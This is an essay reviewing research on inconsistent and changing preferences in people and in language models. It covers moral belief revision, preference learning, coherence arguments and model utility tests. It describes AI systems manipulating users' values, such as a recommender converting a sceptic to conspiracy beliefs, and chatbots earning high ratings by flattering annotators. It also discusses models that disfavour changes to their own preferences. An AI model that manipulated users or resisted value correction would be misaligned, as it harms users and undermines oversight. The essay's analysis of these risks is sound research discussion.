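Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied agreement with the principle that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with it, but most also think it wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Some participants judged the surgeon's case and others an unrelated one, among stories that disguised the study's purpose. They then rated several statements, including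 the principle, without anyone pointing out the conflict.

People who had just read about the surgeon agreed with the principle less. Among the 67 of 195 participants who came back about six hours later, the difference was 0.79 standard deviations in the morning and 0.59 in the evening. A second experiment gave similar results and also included people who rated the principle only in the evening, so they couldn't have been repeating a morning answer. When one of these people who had read about the surgeon was compared with one who hadn't, the one who hadn't gave the higher rating 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. So people seem to have revised the principle without anyone prompting them.

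This is the best evidence here that a conflict can lead people to rethink something they believe, but it has several weaknesses. About two-thirds of the participants dropped out before the evening, although their morning ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who returned. Six hours is also a short time. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person. For them, the surgeon's case would have clarified the wording and helped them describe values they already had, as a defender of latent preferences would expect.

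People may change their rating without changing what they value. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) shows that moral judgements, like prices and choices in gambling experiments, can reverse when researchers ask for them differently. Reading about the surgeon may have affected how people used the scale, or which examples came to mind when they saw the principle again.

Whether the revision was an improvement depends on the standard. It came from considering a real implication of the principle, and most people would accept being asked to think about an example. By those two standards, it does much better than the changes seen in choice blindness studies. But a committed utilitarian would say that people should have kept the principle and changed their minds about the surgeon. As with Savage's gambles, the conflict doesn't determine whether to keep the principle or the judgment about the example.

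Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a direct replication of Horne and colleagues' study. In 2012 Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported a related finding, that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after working on puzzles that encourage reflection. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat this result, and both failed. The 2012 experiment encouraged reflection in general and didn't confront people with a counter-example, so the failed replications are only a mild reason to doubt Horne and colleagues' result.

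Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, studied a much longer process. They asked 137 students in an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton, and 62 students not taking it, about twelve controversies such as abortion and eating meat. Over the semester, the philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale than the other students' views did. The students chose their own courses, but the two groups started out with similar views and similar attitudes to reasoning.

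The philosophy students also said that they had come to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition. Only relying less on intuition was associated with changed views, and only weakly, while relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence. I think this fits the story of Nadia and her two ways of comparing flats. The course presented arguments on both sides of each issue, and a student whose intuition kept clashing with good arguments might have concluded that it was less reliable than she had thought. But Oktar and colleagues didn't record whether individual students noticed such clashes. When they had half of the class spend part of their weekly discussions on how intuition can mislead, it made no clear difference.

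The changes over the semester had more time to settle than changes in a laboratory session would, although the researchers didn't follow the students after the course ended. The students had also accepted the process by signing up for a course that would question their opinions. However, Oktar and colleagues counted moves in either direction equally, so two students who swapped opinions about eating meat would both have counted as changing their minds.

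## Machines that learn from people who are still learning what they want

Someone who uses an AI assistant or a recommender system for a year may change her mind about what she wants, and all that time the system treats her choices as evidence of her preferences. If the learning view is right, she made some of those choices before she knew or had decided what she wanted. How unreliable they are as evidence depends on whether she is discovering fixed tastes or changing what she values.

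### Fixed tastes, discovered slowly

Suppose Rosa joins a film service and watches one film a night. She likes thrillers best but doesn't know it yet, so for the first few weeks she tries all kinds of films. The service sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer like the service can infer. Most methods for inferring preferences assume that people already act more or less as they prefer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume instead that people learn to do so, and model the learning in two ways.

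The first model requires only that the learner does well in the long run. Rosa's regret after T nights is the enjoyment she would have had from her best genre every night, minus the enjoyment she actually had:

regret = T·R(best) − [R(a₁) + R(a₂) + … + R(a_T)],

where R is the reward and a₁, a₂ and so on are the genres she chose. She is a "no-regret" learner if her average regret per night shrinks towards zero. Suppose a thriller is worth 1 to her, a comedy 0.5 and a documentary 0, and she watches ten comedies and five documentaries before settling on thrillers. Her regret reaches 10 and stays there, so it averages 0.1 a night after 100 nights and 0.01 after 1,000.

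The service can find her favourite genre by guessing each night that it is the one she watched the night before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total error is at most her regret plus 1 for the first night, when it has no earlier choice to copy.

But the service may never find out how much she likes anything else. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner who makes the same choice every time. Someone who watches thrillers every night might enjoy nothing else, or might enjoy every genre equally. She behaves identically and has no regret in either case, so any estimate of her tastes must be wrong in at least one of them, however long the service observes her. This matters when the service runs out of thrillers and must recommend something else. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observing people's behaviour isn't enough to separate what they want from their biases,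 but here the difficulty arises even for someone with no biases.

In the second model, as in the noise model, Rosa chooses at random each night, but the probabilities depend on her current estimate of how much she enjoys each genre, and her estimates approach the truth over time. Because she never entirely stops choosing the genres she likes less, the service can count her choices and work out which utilities would produce those frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the service's average error will very probably shrink towards zero, provided that Rosa's own error does. The guarantee applies only once she has tried every genre, and it is weak if she chooses some very rarely.

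Her early choices slow this down. Suppose there are only thrillers and comedies, β is 1, and the true difference in utility is 2, so that she will choose thrillers 88% of the time once she knows her tastes. For the first 20 nights, she thinks the two are equally good and chooses each half the time. The service treats these early choices as if they expressed a taste, so it will typically infer a difference of about 0 after 20 nights, 1.4 after 100 and 1.9 after 1,000. Dropping the oldest choices would help, but the service would have to detect when she had stopped exploring.

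In both models, the true reward is fixed from the first night. This is Plott's discovered preference hypothesis in mathematical form, so the models cover the part of the learning view that someone who considers inconsistency a defect can most easily accept. Rosa's tastes never conflict, and an observer who knew she was exploring would have no inconsistency to explain.

A system that acts on what it infers about a person's preferences can also stop that person from learning what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone choose. In each round, the person asks for an option, the robot decides which option she gets, and only she sees how good it was. If she knows her tastes and slips now and then, the robot can safely give her whatever she has asked for most. But the same rule can fail permanently with someone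 who is still learning. Suppose the first jazz record Samir hears is a bad one. He stops asking for jazz, so the robot never plays it, and neither of them finds out that he would have loved most of it. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can avoid this by sometimes choosing an option the person didn't ask for, and doing so less often over time.

They also found that a person who chooses badly alone can be easy to help. Suppose someone repeats an option whenever it turned out well and switches whenever it disappointed her. If one of two options is good 80% of the time and the other 40%, she will spend a quarter of her time on the worse one for ever. But a robot that knows her rule can infer from each request exactly how the last round went, so it can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the results directly. If the robot looked only at how often she chose each option, it would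 lose most of this information.

### Changing answers about kidneys

If people are learning, their answers should change over time in a way that random slips can't explain. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

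On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed more often on harder comparisons, where each patient had several points in their favour. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes were more than random noise, but the noise model also predicts it, because hard comparisons tend to be close ones. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart two sessions were. This is a better clue that preferences changed, because fixed preferences with a constant level of noise wouldn't produce that pattern. But the correlation was only −0.12, so any real change was probably small for most people.

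Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a version of the Bradley-Terry model separately on each person, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random choices.

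As the sessions went on, many people whose answers were fairly stable relied on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should give more weight to their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should give more weight to the later ones. Their choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers also need to know people's reasons.

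### When the values themselves change

Rosa's service would be right if it waited long enough. Waiting doesn't help when a person's values change, and it may do harm when the system is what changes them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a person a separate reward function for each state of mind she might be in. R_θ(s, a) is how she would rate the system's action a in situation s if her state of mind were θ. The system's actions can change both the situation and θ. Before anyone can say what the system should do, they have to decide which state of mind's ratings to use.

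In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone each day. Bob starts as a sceptic. If the system shows him the theories, he is a believer the next day, and if it leaves him alone, he is a sceptic. As a sceptic, he rates being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. As a believer, he rates being left alone at −100 and seeing them at 100. Over five days, the two simplest policies score as follows.

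| Whose ratings count | Never show them | Show them every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he starts out | 50 | −500 |
| Bob as he is on each day | 50 | 300 |
| Bob as he ends up | 50 | 500 |
| An equal average of the sceptic and the believer | −225 | 0 |

In the second row, Bob hates the first day but enjoys the other four. In the third, he ends up a believer and approves of all five days in hindsight. The last row is a simple addition to the ratings that Carroll and colleagues consider. Three of the four rows favour turning Bob into someone he would have been horrified to become.

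Carroll and colleagues argue that, with some simplification, common training methods resemble the second and third rows. Recommender systems trained on clicks count how satisfied a user is on each day. Annotators rate a chatbot's answers after reading them, so an answer that flatters or misleads them can earn a high rating.

Relying on Bob's first state of mind seems safer, but only because he starts out as a sceptic. If he started as a believer, the system would try to remove any doubts he later had. Even a harmless ambition can cause trouble. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he became.

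Planning over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem either. Over two days, leaving Bob alone scores 20 on his day-by-day ratings and converting him scores 0, so a system that looked only two days ahead wouldn't convert him. But a system that looks only one step ahead will favour clickbait, because it ignores the trust that readers will lose later.

Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same ratings. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can urge her to exercise. While she is tired, she hates being urged, but once she has exercised, she is glad and wants the trainer to continue. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but urge Diana. No formula that uses only the ratings can recommend both, because the ratings are identical.

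The two cases differ in how the change comes about. Bob probably comes to believe false things, while Diana finds out how exercise makes her feel, and she may have hired the trainer for this purpose. Better information and a process the person would accept were also the more promising standards for telling learning from mere change. The model can't directly represent either, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't let people rate a change in their own ratings. So the example is strong evidence that ratings are not enough, but it doesn't settle whether a richer description of the person would be enough.

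Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system. The most cautious allows the system to act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects Bob but leaves Diana on the sofa. They conclude that each of the eight either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

People who haven't made up their minds are probably the most exposed to such influence, as the Swedish experiment with altered political answers suggests.

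### Standards instead of preferences

It may be a mistake to treat anyone's preferences, at any time, as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and that some of those values can't be put on a single scale. A reward function hides this, because it gives every option a number and records that someone prefers A to B without recording why. When a person's preferences change, or differ between home and work, a system whose only task is to satisfy them has no basis for choosing which ones to satisfy. Expected utility theory doesn't provide one, because it requires only that preferences be consistent with each other.

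Tan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For broader systems, they propose standards that suit the system's role. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the ideal of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on what that ideal requires.

Roles supply some of what the ratings leave out. A trainer's job includes urging tired clients to exercise, but no respectable job includes converting people to conspiracy theories so that they'll enjoy reading about them. A role also suggests how to treat someone who is undecided. A good divorce lawyer explains the options and points out where a client's instructions conflict, but doesn't decide for him whether to leave his wife.

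Still, the people who negotiate these standards will have unsettled and conflicting preferences about them too. Even in a profession as old as medicine, good doctors disagree about how hard to press a patient to stop smoking. Tan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and research agenda, not a decisive argument, and someone still has to work out what a good assistant would do for a person whose preferences are changing.

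They also list ways to represent incomplete preferences. One that would be useful sooner is to store a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. If job A's range is 5 to 8 and job B's is 6 to 7, the ranges overlap and the system can treat the question as open. If B's range is 1 to 3, the system can treat A as better. A system that stored only the midpoints, 6.5 for each job in the first case, couldn't distinguish someone who is undecided from someone who doesn't mind which job she gets.

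### Coherence as something to support

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also want standards for how AI systems influence people, and they try to write them as mathematical constraints. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. The system should do what it estimates will be best for the person, within five limits:

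- Her layers of preference shouldn't conflict too much.
- She should be able to endorse the outcome when she looks back on it.
- The system shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, or her preferences conflict, it should keep her options open.

Together, these limits can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Converting Bob would probably make his beliefs less accurate, while urging Diana to exercise wouldn't affect hers. The baseline for her could be what a human trainer would do. Using these limits improves on choosing one of Bob's states of mind and trusting it, although the second limit gives him little protection because, once converted, he would endorse the change.

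The first limit matters most for inconsistent preferences. Kanwal and Tran write it as

D(0) + γ·D(1) + γ²·D(2) + … ≤ ε.

D(t) measures how far the layers would recommend different actions at time t, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and ε is the total conflict allowed. The 20-year-old smoker who can't decide whether to quit might smoke on 90% of occasions if he followed only his short-term wants, and on 10% if he followed only his commitments. One measure that Kanwal and Tran suggest, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, puts this conflict at 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the conflict stays at that level each day, with no discounting and ε set to 10, he will exceed the limit on the nineteenth day. The system would have to reduce the conflict before then, whether or not he had finished thinking. Discounting would extend the deadline, but it would give most weight to conflict in the early days,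 when he has had the least time to think.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between ways of ending the conflict. The score falls to zero whether he stops wanting cigarettes or stops caring about his health. Kanwal and Tran would usually bring practical choices into line with deeper commitments. In their example, someone works longer hours to support her family until the work begins to harm the family, and she then needs to revise her goal. This is good advice for her because she doesn't doubt that her family comes first, but it would be bad advice for Hugo, the food-bank volunteer who called charity a waste of money. A system that applied it to him would tell him to stay at home on Saturdays, in line with his professed values, and he might never find out whether to revise those values.

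So supporting coherence helps people who know which side of a conflict they are on, and may push others towards premature consistency. Kanwal and Tran describe ε as the amount of conflict that the system may *induce*, but their sum also counts conflict the person already had. They could remove much of this pressure with a small change: counting only the conflict that the system adds to a baseline, as they already do for its influence on preferences.

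Their last limit would have the opposite effect, since it would have the system keep the smoker's options open while he is torn. But they describe that limit only in words, while they give a formula for the coherence limit, so a developer who followed the paper closely might well enforce coherence first. The proposal is still a sketch, with no experiments. Kanwal and Tran say they haven't settled how to identify the layers, how to measure conflict or how much of it to allow.

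### Acting on an unsettled answer

Suppose someone in the kidney study saw the same two patients ten times, and chose patient A the first seven times and patient B the last three. A system that learns from her should favour A if she has a fixed preference and sometimes slips, but B if she has been thinking it over. If the system reduces her answers to "A, 70% of the time", it loses their order and would describe her the same way if she had wavered throughout. Yet if her three choices of B had fallen at random among the ten, they would all have come last only one time in 120, so the order is good evidence that something changed. She may have been learning or getting tired, and the order isn't enough to tell which, but it gives the system a reason to ask her.

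Smoothing can also settle a question that the person has left open. Suppose Tessa sometimes asks her AI assistant to draft a letter accepting a job abroad, and sometimes to find her a bigger flat at home. If the assistant infers that she is 60% in favour of going and stops looking for flats, it has begun to decide for her. She may then come to prefer the job because no good flats are left.

An assistant that simply deferred to her would write the letter one day and enquire about flats the next. It would not help her decide, and the employer's deadline might pass before she made up her mind.

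It would do better to tell her that the two requests conflict, ask whether she wants help in choosing, and meanwhile take only steps she can reverse. It could also help her draw the finer distinctions London and Mohseni recommend, and look for options she hasn't considered, such as doing the job partly from home.

This approach also has drawbacks. The assistant's questions could influence her, and most people would soon tire of hearing about every small inconsistency in what they say. The assistant should probably raise a conflict only when it affects something important that would be hard to undo.

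Sometimes a decision can't wait until someone works out what she wants. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, and its system has learned from the judgement of a person who still can't choose between them. The hospital can't decide from her past choices, so it will have to use a rule that doesn't depend on them, such as giving the kidney to whoever has waited longer.

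## Inconsistent preferences in language models

Researchers ask language models which of two outcomes they prefer and check the answers for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, much as psychologists do with people. In this research, a model "prefers" A to B if it tends to pick A over B, whether or not it wants anything.

If inconsistency is a defect, it should become rarer as training improves and models become more capable, just as arithmetic mistakes do. If it is a source of learning, systems that can revise their values should do better than systems with fixed values, at least in some settings. A system trained only to be consistent may also get worse at correcting itself, because it no longer produces the conflicts that would show where it is wrong.

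The learning view could still be right even if more capable models have more consistent preferences. That view is about agents with limited foresight, and a more capable model might have fewer conflicting preferences because they are less useful to it. The predictions about revision and self-correction are more useful for telling the two views apart, but there is less evidence about those predictions.

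### The argument that capable agents become coherent

Many writers on AI safety expect capable agents to become coherent, that is, to make choices that fit a single utility function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah describes the usual argument in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. According to this argument, an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. A capable agent should notice such losses and avoid them.

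Shah objects that coherence rules out no behaviour, because whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other (summarised in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*). A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a utility function that ranks twitching highest. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that pressure towards coherence may still make some behaviour less likely without ruling it out. The scholar with the three contracts could become coherent by coming to value her exact sequence of trades, but she would more probably drop one of her preferences.

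The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley argues that no theorem proves that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy, although writers often cite theorems as proof of this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, links the axioms to a utility function but doesn't mention dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill the gap, but they need further premises, especially to defend completeness.

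Some defenders answer that "coherence theorem" was only a loose name for results linking particular kinds of loss to particular kinds of inconsistency. If so, experiments are still needed to find out whether capable systems become coherent.

### Choosing between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put such questions to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had each model choose between pairs of them. Then they fitted a utility model in which each option x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x):

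P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ, like σ in the Bradley-Terry model, turns a score into a probability.

The chance of a cycle among three randomly chosen options fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% for random answers. A fitted utility function also predicted larger models' choices better. When the options were lotteries, larger models came closer to valuing them at their expected utility. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

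The defect view predicts this, but some of the improvement may only reflect steadier answers. Larger models were also more decisive, and in the noise model a higher β makes cycles rarer without changing the ranking. The method also hides one kind of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between everything.

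In one respect, larger models moved away from the standard theory. When the researchers offered a choice between $1,000 now and another sum one to 60 months later, the larger models' answers fitted a hyperbolic curve better and a constant discount rate worse. Evans and colleagues used such a curve to model Alice and her donuts, and it leads to reversals like Ben's. The researchers didn't test for these reversals directly, since every question included an immediate payment. But the result suggests that greater ability doesn't remove every inconsistency found in people.

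Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their strong preferences. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. Nor does it show that consistency makes systems resist correction, because consistency and reluctance to change both increased with size, and one need not have caused the other.

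### Improving an option step by step

A model's choices can fit a utility function on one list of options but make little sense when the options change slightly. Suppose a model picks a parrot over a bicycle, and a healthier parrot over the original one. It should then pick the healthier parrot over the bicycle. If it picks the bicycle instead, its preferences form a cycle.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each statement, the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a ladder of seven steps. Human reviewers flagged ladders that needed revision, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked the order of the steps. After these checks, 100 of the 146 ladders remained. The researchers then compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each, putting the step first in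 half of the trials.

Each step is better than the last, so a model should pick it over the same statement at least as often as it picked the previous step. If it picks the steps 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 45%, 75% and 90% of the time, it fails because of the drop from 50% to 45%. Each model produced 3,000 such series. The table shows how many series passed and how many had a statistically clear trend across the steps. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the question before answering.

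| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% | 64% | 58% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% | 79% | 76% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 72% | 74% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54% | 74% | 82% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% | 77% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25% | 58% | 86% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | – | 82% | – |
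| Ministral-3B | 58% | – | 84% | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 60% | – | 84% |

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both settings, and the small Ministral-3B did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT models a lot, but it made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less consistent.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97% of the time on average. Many of the failures are therefore real conflicts between a model's own choices.

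The pass rate is hard to interpret, however, because a series that stays level also passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average results hardly changed from step to step, and it had the fewest clear trends. Level results may be reasonable if the other statement is much better or much worse than every step. Reasoning reduced the share of clear trends in all six models tested with and without it, so some of its apparent benefit may come from answers that depend less on the steps.

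The test is also very strict, since losing one more trial out of 20 can make a whole series fail. A version of GLM-4.5 that hadn't been trained to be an assistant passed only 10% of the time, even though a steady trend accounted for 96% of the variation in its results, one of the best fits of any model. The researchers had read its probabilities directly instead of counting choices, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

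These results are compatible with the low rate of preference cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. A utility function fitted to a fixed list of statements gives each one its own number, and nothing links the number for a parrot to the number for a healthier parrot. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the model will treat a new version of a statement sensibly, so checking new cases is a stronger test.

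The rate of cycles also depends on how far apart the options are in utility. In the noise model with β set to 1, three options with utilities of 6, 3 and 0 produce a cycle less than 0.5% of the time, while options with utilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 produce one 23% of the time. Three statements drawn at random from a varied list will often be far apart, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together, so the same language model could do well on a test that uses random statements and badly on one that uses a ladder.

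I think these models most likely have a rough order of preference with many small reversals. Ajayi and colleagues found the fewest passes on topics such as religion and personal freedom, and more on the lives of humans and other species. They suggest that models reproduce moral disagreements in their training data. That would be interesting for the learning view, because models would then be inconsistent on the questions where people are least settled. But these three topics had only eight ladders in total, including just one on religion.

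### Systematic and unsystematic errors

Greater ability may remove some kinds of inconsistency faster than others. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this mainly in tasks with right answers, so their results concern errors and not preferences. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time has no bias and a variance of 16. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". This share is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

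The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

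Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less systematic, although this trend was noisy.

The share of error due to variance can rise even as variance falls. If squared bias falls from 90 to 10 while variance falls from 10 to 5, variance's share rises from 10% to 33%, though the answers have become steadier. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small models to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve. Larger versions had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster. This fits the prediction that ability reduces inconsistency, and suggests that inconsistency may decline slowly on hard problems.

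The researchers also averaged several answers from the same model. As theory predicts, this reduced variance but left bias unchanged. Training a model to be consistent could have the same limitation. If a model gives three different answers in ten attempts at a question, a developer can see that something needs checking. If training made the model give the same wrong answer all ten times, the developer would lose that warning, as Nadia would if she used only her lists.

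The ladder test shows how this could happen. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers could use their measures as a reward in training. But a model that rejected every step of every ladder would pass all 3,000 times, since its results would never fall. Rewarding the pass rate alone could therefore teach a model to ignore differences that ought to affect its choices. Neither group tested this prediction by training models this way and checking whether they became worse at correcting themselves.

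### Agents that revise their values

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, came closer to testing whether revising values helps. They had Claude Opus 5 agents improve a program over 15 sessions. At the start of each session, the agent read a short statement of values. The "openness" statement said to prefer bold changes to safe ones, and the "conservation" statement said to reuse proven approaches. These and two other statements, "enhancement" and "transcendence", came from a psychological theory of human values. For comparison, some agents received irrelevant text or a sentence saying they had no values.

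When values were fixed, agents with openness values did best across six tasks combined, and agents with conservation values did worst. On one of these tasks, a programming contest problem about drawing a polygon, the researchers also let agents rewrite their values in every session. The table shows the average scores from ten runs of each kind.

| Starting values | Fixed | Open to revision |
|---|---|---|
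| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

Revision cut the gap between the best and worst averages by two thirds. Agents that started with openness did worse when they could revise it than when they had to keep it, while agents that started with conservation did better. The other changes could easily be due to chance. The average across all six rows fell slightly, from about 548,300 to 546,300.

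The conservation agents' improvement fits the learning view's prediction that revision helps in some settings, in this case when the starting values are unhelpful. But the statistical evidence for this improvement is borderline, and weaker than the evidence that revision harmed the openness agents. Both groups moved towards the score of agents with no values, so a simpler explanation is that they drifted back to the model's usual behaviour.

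The revised statements also grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task, so the agents may have been writing themselves programming advice more than changing their values. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether the new statements helped on other tasks.

The experiment also tests revision rather than inconsistency, because agents could change their values without noticing a conflict. A better test would give agents two conflicting statements. Some would have to choose between them immediately, while others could work with both for several sessions before deciding. If the second group did better on new tasks, that would support March's case for tolerating inconsistency for a while.

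### Attitude change in GPT-4o

People sometimes change their opinions to match an essay they chose to write, as in the 1967 experiment. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for the same effect in GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated topic in statistics. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin on four questions.

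The larger of two experiments had 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The figures below are average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
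| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the views in the essays it had written. The gap between its ratings after the two Putin essays was about a third larger when the researchers had offered it a choice. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another AI model, didn't explain the result.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) showed that GPT-4o's ratings shifted even when the user supplied the essay instead of asking GPT-4o to write it. A language model's answers depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so a flattering essay can make a flattering rating more likely without anything like discomfort about a conflict.

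This convincingly explains the basic shift, but Cummins and colleagues didn't vary whether GPT-4o had a choice. They explain the effect of choice more generally, by the fact that small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's output. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and offered new data against the critique.

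Whatever the cause, this isn't the kind of change the learning view describes. GPT-4o gained no new information about Putin by writing an essay from what it had already learned in training. The researchers had also switched off its memory between conversations, so neither the essay nor its effects would carry over to the next conversation.

The result is also weak evidence about why people change their minds. GPT-4o learned from human writing, so it may reproduce a human pattern without the process that causes it in people. Lehr and colleagues think mimicry is the most likely explanation, and say that nobody knows how closely the mechanisms match. The same caution applies to hyperbolic discounting and reversals on ladders. To draw conclusions about people from a model's inconsistencies, researchers would need evidence that the same mechanism produces inconsistencies in both models and people.

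A language model could still be a counterexample to the claim that all agents need inconsistent preferences to acquire new values. It would have to keep a single consistent ranking at every moment and acquire new values as well as people do. Even then, people might need inconsistent preferences to learn this way.
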